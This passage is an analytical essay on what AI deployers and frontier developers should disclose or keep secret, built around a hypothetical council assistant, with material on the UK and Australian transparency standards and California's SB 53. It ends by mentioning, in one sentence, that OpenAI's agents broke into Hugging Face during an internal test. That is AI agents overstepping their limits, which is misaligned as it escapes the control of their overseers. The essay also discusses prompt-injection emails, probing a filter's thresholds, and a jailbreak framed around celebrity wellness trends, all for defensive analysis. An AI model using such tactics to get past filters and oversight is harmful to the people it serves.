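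These arguments are strongest for designs that many people use. Hall and colleagues cite security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix flaws promptly. Thousands of specialists have a reason to study a common encryption method, but hardly anyone except a thief has a reason to study one housing office's mail filter.

It may be more useful to ask which secrets an organisation relies on. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that cryptographers keep plenty of secrets but choose them carefully. They prefer keys to designs because an organisation can use a different key in each place, so losing one does limited damage. They can also calculate how long a random key would take to guess. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion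 a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. Nobody can do the same calculation for the office's £200 approval threshold, which a thief might guess immediately because it is a round number.

Sometimes there is no good key to rely on. The post's example is a troopship, whose route the navy has to keep secret because it can't encrypt the ship.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

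Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to explain why computer experts and soldiers disagree about secrecy. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and, separately, how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
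|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The housing office's street address belongs in the public domain. A well-tested encryption method fits the open-source case, and the position of a hidden alarm fits the military one. News of a flaw in a popular email program fits the information-sharing case. Criminals could use the news, but every other customer needs it too, so it is hard to decide whom to tell first.

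How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could have found out anyway. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagines a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if he survives or his friends see him fall, they will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is. The pit is a good defence only if attacks are rare, attackers learn little from them, or attackers don't talk to each other.

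Attacks on computers usually take few resources and happen often, and attackers can share what they learn within minutes. Swire reports that US military computers already faced more than 10,000 attacks a month in 2001. Someone who writes to Version C can likewise send as many emails as he likes and see which ones get an answer.

Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go unnoticed by an intruder who walks past it many times. Monitoring can therefore stay secret much longer than a barrier can, unless the defender's response gives it away. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before letting the telegram become public, it worked hard to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, so that Germany would keep using the broken code. Similarly, if the housing office blocks a sender one minute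 after he tries to change a bank account, he learns that someone is watching that field.

Swire noted that many amateur attackers followed ready-made scripts and were lost when one step didn't work, so even weak secrecy stopped some of them. AI may reduce the protection secrecy gives. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) writes that mass attacks such as worms typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. He models attackers that vary each attempt or learn from earlier ones, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can do a great deal to compensate.

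An attacker who sends 100 different emails is almost certain to get at least one past a filter that catches 95% of them. Adding a second, independent check that is just as good cuts his chance to 22%. In practice the two checks might share a weakness, and an attacker who learns from his failures would look for it.

Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate organisations use the same product, nobody can inform only the honest ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. Like an army, the housing office can order fixes to its own settings, so it gains little by publishing them. But it can't order a fix for the thousands of other customers who use the model it rents.

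Swire's model won't settle every argument. It ranks factors as high or low without attaching numbers, which is why *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an admiring review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls it semi-mathematical. People with something to hide may also choose rankings that favour secrecy. Swire warns in his draft that government agencies, which face no competition, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. A city council's judgement that its details would help attackers "a lot" therefore deserves some scepticism.

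### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that under ideal conditions it makes no difference to security whether a system is open or closed. The model that Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, uses comes from research on software testing. Testers find the most obvious flaws first and the rarer ones more slowly. After a long period of testing and repair, the chance that the next test finds a security failure is roughly:

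> E ≈ K / t

Here t is the amount of testing so far and K reflects how good the software was to begin with. If K is 1, a system with 10,000 hours of testing will run for about 10,000 more hours before it fails.

Suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers have full access and only the attackers work blind, the attackers' success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the testers work blind too, their t hours remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours of testing with full access. More flaws remain, and the attackers are slower to find them by the same factor:

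> E ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

If λ is 4, testing blind for 10,000 hours is equivalent to testing with full access for only 2,500. An attacker who had the design would then break the system in about 2,500 hours. Without the design, he would need four times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same time he would have needed if the system had been open from the start.

A supplier might hope to keep an advantage by sharing the design only with its own staff. Anderson thinks this advantage would soon fade for a large commercial product. A few dozen employees may test the product with full access to the design, but tens of thousands of outside trial users then test it without that access, and they do far more testing in total.

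Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that the equivalence result dismayed people who took it as a general claim that open systems are no better. He had meant it as a starting point for finding out what gives one side an advantage in practice, such as the supplier's behaviour. His team found that companies often kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when publicity forced them to. One company used up a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

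The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a system contains a million flaws, each so rare that it would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one, so he can expect to succeed after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, with only a one in 1,000 chance that they include the attacker's. Prompt injection may well resemble this case, because an attacker can keep rewording his instruction. If so, neither publishing the filter's details nor hiding them would help the defender much.

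The housing office also differs from Anderson's ideal case because openness helps both sides equally only if both do the testing. If the office published its filter settings, thieves might study them closely while its overworked staff did no extra testing.

### Which details are worth hiding

The table ranks six kinds of configuration detail by what they would probably be worth to someone attacking Version C.

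| Detail | What the attacker gains | How easily he could discover it | How easily the office can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Immediate access | Hard to guess if random, but he may steal them | In minutes, once it knows of the theft |
| Monitoring gaps | A time or place to act unseen | Hard, because an attack seldom reveals them | In weeks, if it has to hire someone |
| Software versions | A known attack that works | Often by probing | In hours or days, if a repair exists |
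| Filter thresholds | Attempts that pass the first time | By repeated attempts | In minutes, but with more false alarms or missed attacks |
| System prompt | Hints about the assistant's rules | By using the assistant | In minutes |
| Overall design | Less time spent on research | From tenders, suppliers and former staff | In months or years |

The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily change places. For example, an old software version with a well-known flaw could be more useful to a thief than a gap in monitoring.

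**Credentials** include passwords, encryption keys and the access tokens that programs use. In the Drift case, the intruder needed only stolen tokens to reach customers' databases. Keeping credentials secret has no downside, because publishing them helps no honest person. The office should still prepare for a leak, for example by giving each connection its own token so that a stolen email token doesn't open the payment tool.

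**Monitoring gaps** come next because they are hard to discover from outside and slow to close. Suppose nobody reads the alerts between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. Publishing this would give a thief 62 hours to work undisturbed. The office can still say that it monitors the assistant, which might deter some people. But former IT staff also know about the gap, so the office should rely on secrecy only until it can arrange weekend cover.

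**Software versions** are useful to attackers because lists of known flaws are public. If the office named the exact version of its mail software, a thief could look up which attacks work on it. He could also try every recent attack without knowing the version, so hiding it gives limited protection. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that fully disclosing a flaw to the public didn't change the total volume of attacks but made them come earlier in the flaw's life. The effect was greater when more flaws were being reported, perhaps because security staff were busy. Fast repairs are therefore especially important. An office that installs them within a day has little to fear from publishing its version number, but one that takes three months is in danger even if it hides the number.

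An attacker who knows a filter's thresholds can work around them. Hall and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people have a reason to aim for it. They know of no good parallel in older security research, where publishing how a system works doesn't by itself make the system less useful.

But a patient attacker can often measure a threshold. Suppose Version C also refunds overpaid rent. A tenant could overpay by £500, ask for the money back and see whether it arrives within a minute or only after a clerk has looked at the request. He gets the money back either way. By halving the range each time, he can find a threshold anywhere between £0 and £1,000 to within a pound in ten attempts in all.

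Hiding this number also has a real drawback, because without it a tenants' association can't tell whether human approval is a meaningful check. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that a description of an AI system without its metrics is likely to be seriously incomplete.

**The system prompt** should contain nothing that an attacker can use directly, although it looks sensitive. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords out of it. OWASP notes that an attacker can work out many of the prompt's rules without knowing its exact wording, by sending messages and watching the replies.

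Suppose Version B's prompt included an instruction to open only the current tenant's file. The office would be making a mistake if it relied on the model to follow this instruction, which someone might read and find a way round, when software could block access to every other file. Once the office had fixed that, a leaked prompt would reveal little more than a preference for plain English and a rule about medical notes.

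**The overall design** is the part of the configuration least useful to a thief, if the controls are sound. He can learn much of it from the council's published contracts or a supplier's list of customers. The office can't replace it quickly, so it is a bad secret to rely on. It is also the part that outsiders are best placed to improve. Another council might notice, for instance, that the assistant reads strangers' emails and requests payments in the same session.

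Details can be more useful to an attacker together than separately. A dishonest employee might record false overpayments on several tenants' files and replace their bank account numbers with his own. If he knows about the £200 threshold, the £1,000 daily limit and the unwatched weekends, he can take five refunds of £199 each on Friday evening, Saturday and Sunday, and have £2,985 before anyone reads an alert. An outsider who knew only one of these facts would probably do worse.

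### An experiment with one disclosed fact

Studies of AI defences generally find that attacks work better the more the attacker knows. It is harder to say how much a particular disclosure helps an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured what attackers gain from learning only whether the defender's model has any defence at all.

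Fenaux and colleagues studied attacks on image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. An attacker changes a picture so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat. He can't examine or query the target model, so he prepares the picture on his own practice model, known as a surrogate, and hopes it also fools the target. Defenders can use a model trained or modified to resist such attacks. The researchers tried nine attacks across 181 models and two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

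Attackers usually did better when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. On ImageNet, averaged across the attacks, an undefended target got 57% of the altered images wrong when the surrogate was also undefended, but at most 32% wrong when the surrogate was defended. Against defended targets, a defended surrogate worked better, though only by about two to three percentage points. An attacker therefore has a reason to find out whether the target is defended.

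The cost of telling him becomes clear when the situation is set up as a game. The attacker chooses a surrogate and the defender chooses a target model. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, these are the percentages of images that the target gets wrong:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

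Suppose the defender must announce a fixed choice of model, which the attacker then matches. An undefended model would misclassify 58.16% of the images and a defended one 36.41%, so she chooses the defended model.

If she can keep her choice secret, she can do slightly better by varying it. Let q be the probability that she uses the undefended model. The attacker can then expect these error rates:

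> With an undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q
>
> With a defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The defender's best choice is the q that makes the two equal, because the attacker then gains nothing by preferring either surrogate:

> q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.2153

She should use the undefended model about 21.5% of the time. Her error rate is then 36.07%, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 images in 5,000.

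Fenaux and colleagues repeated this comparison for every attack and both collections. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. They also tried a more realistic game in which the attacker could choose among the attacks as well as the surrogates. There, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. They conclude that disclosing even this single fact can sometimes damage security.

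The defender sometimes uses an undefended model because defences make a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. With no attack, the defended ImageNet models got 28.34% of images wrong on average and the undefended ones 24.22%. If we subtract these ordinary mistakes from the table, the attack does less damage to the defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses, and the defender loses nothing by announcing that model. In this game, secrecy is useful only because it lets the defender avoid some of the loss of accuracy that the defence causes.

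In the experiment's CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack prepared on an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 4.61 points, while the best one prepared on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points. A company that tested its defence only against attackers who didn't know about it would have badly underestimated the danger.

### What the defender actually has to hide

Fenaux and colleagues compare a secret choice of model with a fixed, public one. Their figures also show what would happen to a defender who publishes her probabilities of choosing each model and hides only which one she drew, a case they don't consider.

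Suppose the defender announces that she uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time and draws again for every image. The attacker can now put q into the two formulas above, but both surrogates still give him 36.07%. In any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who has chosen the best probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. The 0.34-point loss therefore comes from announcing a fixed choice, and the defender can avoid it while being open about her method. She needs to hide only the draw, which works like one of Kerckhoffs's keys. It is random, she replaces it constantly, and losing one draw doesn't help the attacker with the next.

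The same figures show what happens if she loses them all. An attacker who always knew the draw would match it every time:

> 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 41.09

At 41.09%, the defender would do much worse than if she always used the defended model openly. The possible gain from keeping the draws secret is small, and the possible loss if the attacker learns them is almost 14 times as large. She should therefore stop mixing and use the defended model if the chance that the attacker knows each draw is above about 7%.

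Results for image classifiers may not carry over to deployments of language models. The attacker in the experiment gets one attempt at each image and no feedback, and by Swire's reasoning, secrecy should be especially useful in those conditions. Someone who attacks Version C can send many emails and read the replies. But that attacker might also learn far more from a full configuration than whether a defence exists. The advantage attackers gain from a language model's published settings could therefore be smaller or much larger than one percentage point.

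The idea of hiding only the draw is still useful to the housing office. It could send one in ten of the refunds below £200 to a clerk, chosen at random, and publish the rule. The dishonest employee needs 25 refunds of £199 to steal £4,975 over five days. The chance that a clerk checks at least one of them is 93%, whether or not he has read the rule:

> 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

The office has to randomly pick which refunds to check. If a clerk checked every tenth refund, the employee could count them and avoid cheating on those.

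## What public statements say and what they leave out

The housing office can publish its rule about random checks because a thief who has read it still doesn't know which refunds a clerk will look at. Most of Version C's other settings need more thought. The person who drafts the office's public statement could go through the internal record of the system and ask four questions about each entry:

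- Who outside the office needs this fact, and what for?
- What could an attacker do with it?
- Could he find it out anyway?
- Would a more general sentence serve readers just as well?

Suppose a clerk must approve every refund above £200. A tenants' association needs to know whether that approval is a real check. A thief could use the threshold to keep his requests below it, although he could also discover it with about ten overpayments. These considerations conflict, but it is better for a public statement to describe the check without giving the number.

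Suppose the office makes 1,700 refunds a year: 1,600 deposits averaging £900, and 100 repayments of overpaid rent averaging £120. If clerks approve all the deposits and a random tenth of the small repayments, they see 95% of the refunds and 99% of the money. The association learns more from these percentages than from the £200 limit, since it doesn't know how many refunds exceed that amount. If the limit were £20,000, both figures would drop to about 10%, the share that clerks check at random.

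The table applies the questions to five items in Version C.

| Item | Internal entry | Public sentence | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields the assistant can change | Repair status, moving-out date and preferred language. No permission for bank details, phone numbers or email addresses | The same list, in full | There is no difference. A thief can't use the list to get round the permissions, and tenants learn that the assistant can't change their bank details |
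| Refund approval | A clerk approves refunds above £200. Unapproved refunds stop at £1,000 a day | "Last year, staff approved 95% of refunds, which made up 99% of the money." | The limits show a thief how much to ask for. The percentages are a better measure of how much staff check |
| Monitoring | Nobody reads alerts from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. Weekend cover starts on 1 March | "We record everything the assistant does, and staff review alerts." | The hours show a thief when to act |
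| Mail software | Version 8.2.1, with a repair for a known flaw due on Thursday | "We install urgent security updates within seven days. Last year we missed this target once." | A thief could look up attacks on that version. Readers need to know how fast the office makes repairs |
| Email filter | Stops emails that score above 0.85. In March, 14 test emails got past it (wordings attached) | "In March, independent testers sent 200 attack emails to a copy of the system. The filter missed 14. None led to a payment or a change of bank details." | The score and the wordings would help a thief write a fifteenth |

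If the list of fields had included phone numbers, the drafter might well have felt uneasy about publishing it. The office should then have taken away that permission instead of hiding the list.

The public sentence about monitoring is the vaguest of the five, and it is true only because it doesn't mention hours. If the drafter added "at all times" to reassure readers, the office would be deceiving its tenants as well as thieves. The security reason for leaving out the hours ends on 1 March, when weekend cover starts. The office can then publish the new hours and disclose the earlier gap.

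The drafter should then read the sentences together, alongside whatever else the office publishes. A job advert for a "weekend security analyst (new post)" would reveal the gap in weekend security cover, however carefully she had worded the statement.

### Open design, restricted exploit details

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, take a similar middle position on system cards. They would publish a system's design, the methods used to evaluate it, its governance and its main hazards in general terms. They would share test prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels.

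Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work for the open-source software company Red Hat, argue from the history of open-source software. They write that early critics feared published code would help attackers, but that in practice outside scrutiny led people to find more flaws and fix them sooner. The analogy is weaker for the housing office's system because few honest outsiders will study it.

Deciding what to publish and what to withhold is also harder than the summary suggests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate the cards automatically from a system's own files, including its filter thresholds, so a developer would have to remove the thresholds before publication. They also criticise existing cards for leaving out patch levels and rate limits. The drafter has just decided to withhold the housing office's equivalents, which are its software version and its £1,000 daily limit.

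Their worked example suggests a way to handle some of these cases. Users of an imaginary health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer makes a filter more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the system prompt. It then publishes a new version of the card with an identifier for the hazard, a short description of the trick, and a summary of both changes, but keeps the detailed incident report internal. The developer can be fairly open about the trick because it has already tested and installed the fix.

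### The British and Australian standards

Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a public body publishes a separate record for each tool, in two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and contains the tool's name, a short description, a website and a contact address. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It covers who is responsible for the tool, why the body uses it, how it fits into decisions, how people can appeal, its technical design and data, and its risks.

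The guidance includes a fictional record for a council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. In the record, admissions staff review the results and can override them, and parents have two weeks to appeal. The technical part includes the model's version number, a link to a diagram of the system, and a minimum score of 0.85 on a measure of fairness, below which the council reconfigures the model. Once a team has the information, writing a record usually takes three to five hours.

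The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records from central government departments, and from related bodies that deal with the public, for tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. Version C would be such a tool, since it processes tenants' emails and orders their refunds. The policy doesn't bind a city council, but the UK government recommends the standard to the whole public sector.

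UK officials decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the full internal record under freedom-of-information law. They publish whatever they would release in reply, and remove or generalise the rest. They publish nothing only in the rare case where they could not confirm that the tool exists. The government usually expects them to give less detail rather than omit information entirely. For example, they might name the types of data a tool uses without listing the sources. If they withhold a whole field, the government recommends that they mark it "EXEMPT" and give a reason.

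The UK government advises people drafting ATRS records to work out with security staff which technical details readers need and which create an unnecessary risk. It suggests giving a team's email address instead of a named person's, which makes targeted phishing harder. But it warns that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence". If the information in a record would endanger a tool, the tool very probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

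Under the standard set by Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, each agency must publish one statement that explains why it does or doesn't use AI and classifies its uses by type and field. The agency must also state whether the public may interact with the AI or be significantly affected by it, outline its monitoring and safeguards, and provide contact details for questions and safety concerns. It must update the statement at least once a year and may also publish a register of individual uses.

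The Australian standard has no separate rule for security-sensitive facts. It exempts defence and intelligence agencies, and other agencies' statements are so general that they seldom involve such facts. This approach is simple, but it makes omissions hard to see. A British reader who finds "EXEMPT" in the system design field knows what is missing and can ask about it. Australian statements have no such field, so a reader can't tell whether the agency withheld the design for security reasons or never thought about it.

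### What Australian agencies published

In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) studied how agencies applied the first version of the Australian standard. About six months after the February 2025 deadline, they began looking for statements, first with automated web searches and then on each agency's website. They collected 110, including some from bodies that didn't have to publish one. One member of the team read and coded them all.

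| Finding | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---|
| The agency doesn't use AI | 14 |
| Readers can't tell whether it uses AI | 5 |
| The agency repeats or paraphrases the standard's wording on public impact | 19 |
| Human oversight isn't mentioned | 14, of which 7 were from agencies using AI |
| No mention of having appointed an accountable official | 11, of which 8 were from agencies using AI |

The researchers call one common pattern "literal compliance", in which an agency responds to every point in the standard but tells readers almost nothing. The Treasury denied having any AI that people might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never deals with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them a lot but a member of staff is involved. The Federal Police wrote of "exploring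 opportunities to enrich data", which might refer to removing noise from a recording or to predicting who will commit a crime.

The problem with the Treasury's sentence came partly from the standard, which had combined several questions in one. In the current version, the Digital Transformation Agency asks about direct interaction and significant impact separately. It still doesn't ask which decisions AI makes without a person, a question Weatherall and colleagues recommended including.

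Some agencies did much better under the same rules. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, explained that it had a fully automated tool for checking trade marks, which the public used directly. The Australian Research Council gave the name, phone number and email address of its accountable official.

The first version of the standard had few means of enforcement. Weatherall and colleagues found no penalties for agencies that ignored it, and they could not find statements for 30 bodies that might have been bound by it. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) listed 92 bodies it considered compliant, including one that had closed in 2014, for which the researchers found neither a website nor a statement. In March, the DTA (2026) published a central register of statements, which the researchers had recommended. The register's page, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, leaves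 each agency responsible for its own content.

Two studies of the Australian statements differ on monitoring, probably because they defined it differently. Pan and colleagues found that 92% of their 101 statements covered measures to monitor AI, whereas Weatherall and colleagues report that very few set out a monitoring or evaluation process. Pan and colleagues counted a statement if the theme of monitoring appeared anywhere in it, so "we monitor our AI systems" would have been enough. They also noticed that social services agencies said they had human oversight but generally didn't explain how staff reviewed the AI's work or how often they intervened.

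The statements leave out detail and are still hard to read. Pan and colleagues found that the median statement required a college-level reader, about the same as the privacy policies they used for comparison. They also used an AI model to grade the language, and it rated none of the statements as written in simple words.

### Missing settings and missing commitments

Frontier developers have more to protect than an agency with an office copilot, so we might expect them to leave out more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scored 0% if the developer didn't mention it and 100% if the developer met it to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

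These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. They also calculated that a developer that copied the best published practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A developer that calls these disclosures impractical therefore has to explain why at least one competitor was able to make each of them.

Security can justify some of what the frameworks leave out about a developer's configuration, meaning how it has set up its protections, because a thief may be able to use details such as the settings of an access system. That reason does not extend to the developer's commitments, which are what it promises to do, who must do it, and what standard the result has to meet. Knowing who has the authority to stop a release, for example, does not help a thief.

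Much of what Stelling and colleagues found missing was of the second kind. More than half of the twelve developers scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. None of these measures protects a model from theft. The developers did better on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

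Companies' scores for protecting model weights ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages on its security that named the encryption standards it uses. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key needs to stay secret, and those pages don't reveal one. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. Google DeepMind linked its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels, so outsiders can learn which attackers the company means to stop without learning its security settings.

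Stelling and colleagues also found no developer with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them may succeed. Such a target is different from a filter threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. A thief who knows that the housing office's filter stops emails scoring above 0.85 can rewrite his email until it scores 0.84, but knowing that the office wants 99% of attacks to fail doesn't help him in this way. OpenAI has since published such a figure for Astra, but that result doesn't commit the company to achieving the same with its next model.

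The scores measure what developers publish, and a developer may do more or less than it publishes. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped one of the twelve developers, G42, write its framework, which came third. The researchers scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so that score is out of date. These problems cast more doubt on the ranking than on the finding about missing commitments, which readers can check against the frameworks.

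### Trade secrets, liability and embarrassment

When security doesn't explain a missing commitment, one possible motive is competition. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that some developers publish only enough to remain competitive. The researchers accept that a unique, carefully assembled set of training data deserves protection, but think the industry treats far too much ordinary information as secret.

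The UK government also believes that commercial exemptions would undermine the ATRS if officials applied them too broadly. It expects companies that sell tools to public bodies to accept this level of openness, and advises those bodies to say so when they invite bids. The housing office could do this before it signs a contract for its assistant. The supplier might reasonably want to protect the design of its filter, but the number of refunds the office's clerks approve is not its trade secret.

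Liability is another reason to leave details out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that readers may treat a documented risk as evidence of negligence. If a company admits that its filter missed 14 of 200 attacks, a lawyer could cite that figure against it. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers can also be fined up to $1 million under a Californian law for violating their own frameworks, so they have a reason to make few, vague promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may increase liability, but argue that this is the accountability the frameworks are meant to provide.

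Organisations may also want to avoid embarrassment. The UK government warns public bodies that an ATRS record may attract press attention, and advises them to have their communications staff ready. Disclosing the housing office's unwatched weekends would bring bad publicity and help thieves, and its managers may not know which worries them more.

Some information may be missing simply because a supplier holds it or because nobody has time to keep the document up to date. Pan and colleagues found that small agencies often use a larger department's computer systems and refer to its policies, so a reader needs both organizations' statements to understand the small agency's AI.

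One way to separate these motives is to ask whether the reason for secrecy would still apply after the gap is fixed. Once the office has weekend cover, publishing the old gap no longer helps a thief, but it is still embarrassing and could create legal risk. The office could record a reason and an end date for every omission. It should also publish the reason next to each omission where it can, as the UK government recommends for exempt fields. The notice on Anthropic's redacted safeguards report doesn't do this.

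### Telling strong controls from weak ones

Critics' more basic complaint about vague statements is that they don't show whether a control is strong, weak or absent. "A member of staff oversees refunds" could describe an office where clerks check 99% of the money refunded, one with an approval limit so high that no refund ever reaches it, or one that hasn't yet built the approval step.

Defenders can reply that most organisations don't want to be caught lying. This has some force. Suppose a tenant thinks, before she reads the sentence, that there is a 50% chance the control is strong, a 30% chance it is weak and a 20% chance it doesn't exist. If every office would publish the sentence regardless, she learns nothing from it. If only half of the offices without a control would risk it, the chance that hers has none falls from 20% to about 11%:

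> 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

But the odds that the control is strong rather than weak are still five to three, because an office with a weak control can publish the sentence without lying.

Another reply is that these documents were never meant for this purpose. Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test* reported that auditors, developers and disability advocates complained they couldn't assess the impact of agencies' AI from the first Australian statements. Lucy Poole, the official in charge of the policy, answered that agencies only had to give an overview. Pan and colleagues also think the statements suit organisational accountability but can't replace checks on the systems themselves.

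It is reasonable to publish an overview instead of the full configuration of Version C, but the overview can still include facts that distinguish good protection from bad. The table shows what three offices could truthfully publish about how they approve refunds.

| Fact | Strong control | Weak control | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Staff approved 99% of the money refunded last year | Staff approved none of last year's refunds | The assistant makes refunds without approval |
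| Test results | Testers made 200 false requests, and none led to a payment | Testers made 200 false requests, and 61 led to a payment | No tests so far |
| Dates | In use since February, last tested in September | In use since February, last tested before the office connected the payment tool | Planned for next year |
| Responsible person | The head of tenancy finance, who can stop all payments | The IT help desk, which has to ask the supplier to stop payments | Nobody yet |
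| Known limits | Doesn't stop a member of staff who falsifies a tenant's record | Doesn't cover refunds below the approval limit | All refunds depend on the assistant |

The office with the strong control gives away very little by publishing its entry. A dishonest employee already knows that he can falsify records, and the test results may deter a thief. The other two offices have a real security reason to keep quiet, since their entries would help a thief. They could delay publication while they fix the problem, but they shouldn't reassure tenants with a sentence about oversight in the meantime.

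If well-protected offices routinely published such facts, an office's silence would also be informative. A tenant could reasonably ask why her landlord had no test results when the neighbouring city did. The landlord would have to give a reason, which might be innocent, since a small office may not be able to afford independent testers.

An office could still mislead readers with true figures, for example by asking its testers to try only clumsy attacks or by counting a request as checked when a clerk spent two seconds on it. It should therefore name the testers and describe the kinds of attack they tried, without publishing their exact wording. Even with those additions, the facts about the strong control would take fewer than 150 words, less than a third the length of the median Australian statement.

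## What the law lets developers withhold

The housing office can decide whether to publish its test results, but frontier developers have less choice. California has required them to publish safety documents since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to publish some of their safety documents.

These regimes require publication but let developers remove passages for listed reasons. Some also require the developer to explain what it removed, or to keep the full text in case an official asks for it. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary.

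### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased model weights. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

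When releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a short report with facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may put all this in a system card.

The act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, which is close to the threshold in OpenAI's framework. The theft of every deposit the housing office holds would fall far below that threshold.

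A developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

For example, a developer might write, "We have removed the number of people who must approve access to the weights, because an attacker could use it to work out how many people to bribe." A reader then knows that the approval rule exists and can judge whether the reason is plausible. She would learn much less from "removed for security reasons", and it isn't clear whether that wording would satisfy the act.

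Developers don't have to send the unredacted text to anyone. The state's Attorney General, who enforces the act, can demand documents during an investigation, but investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A developer may therefore be able to redact a failed test, but it can't then write that its model passed every test.

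The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can incur it. Late changes to the bill cut this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators also removed assessments of models used inside the company from the public disclosure rules. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them. The public therefore gets the least information about internal use, although OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

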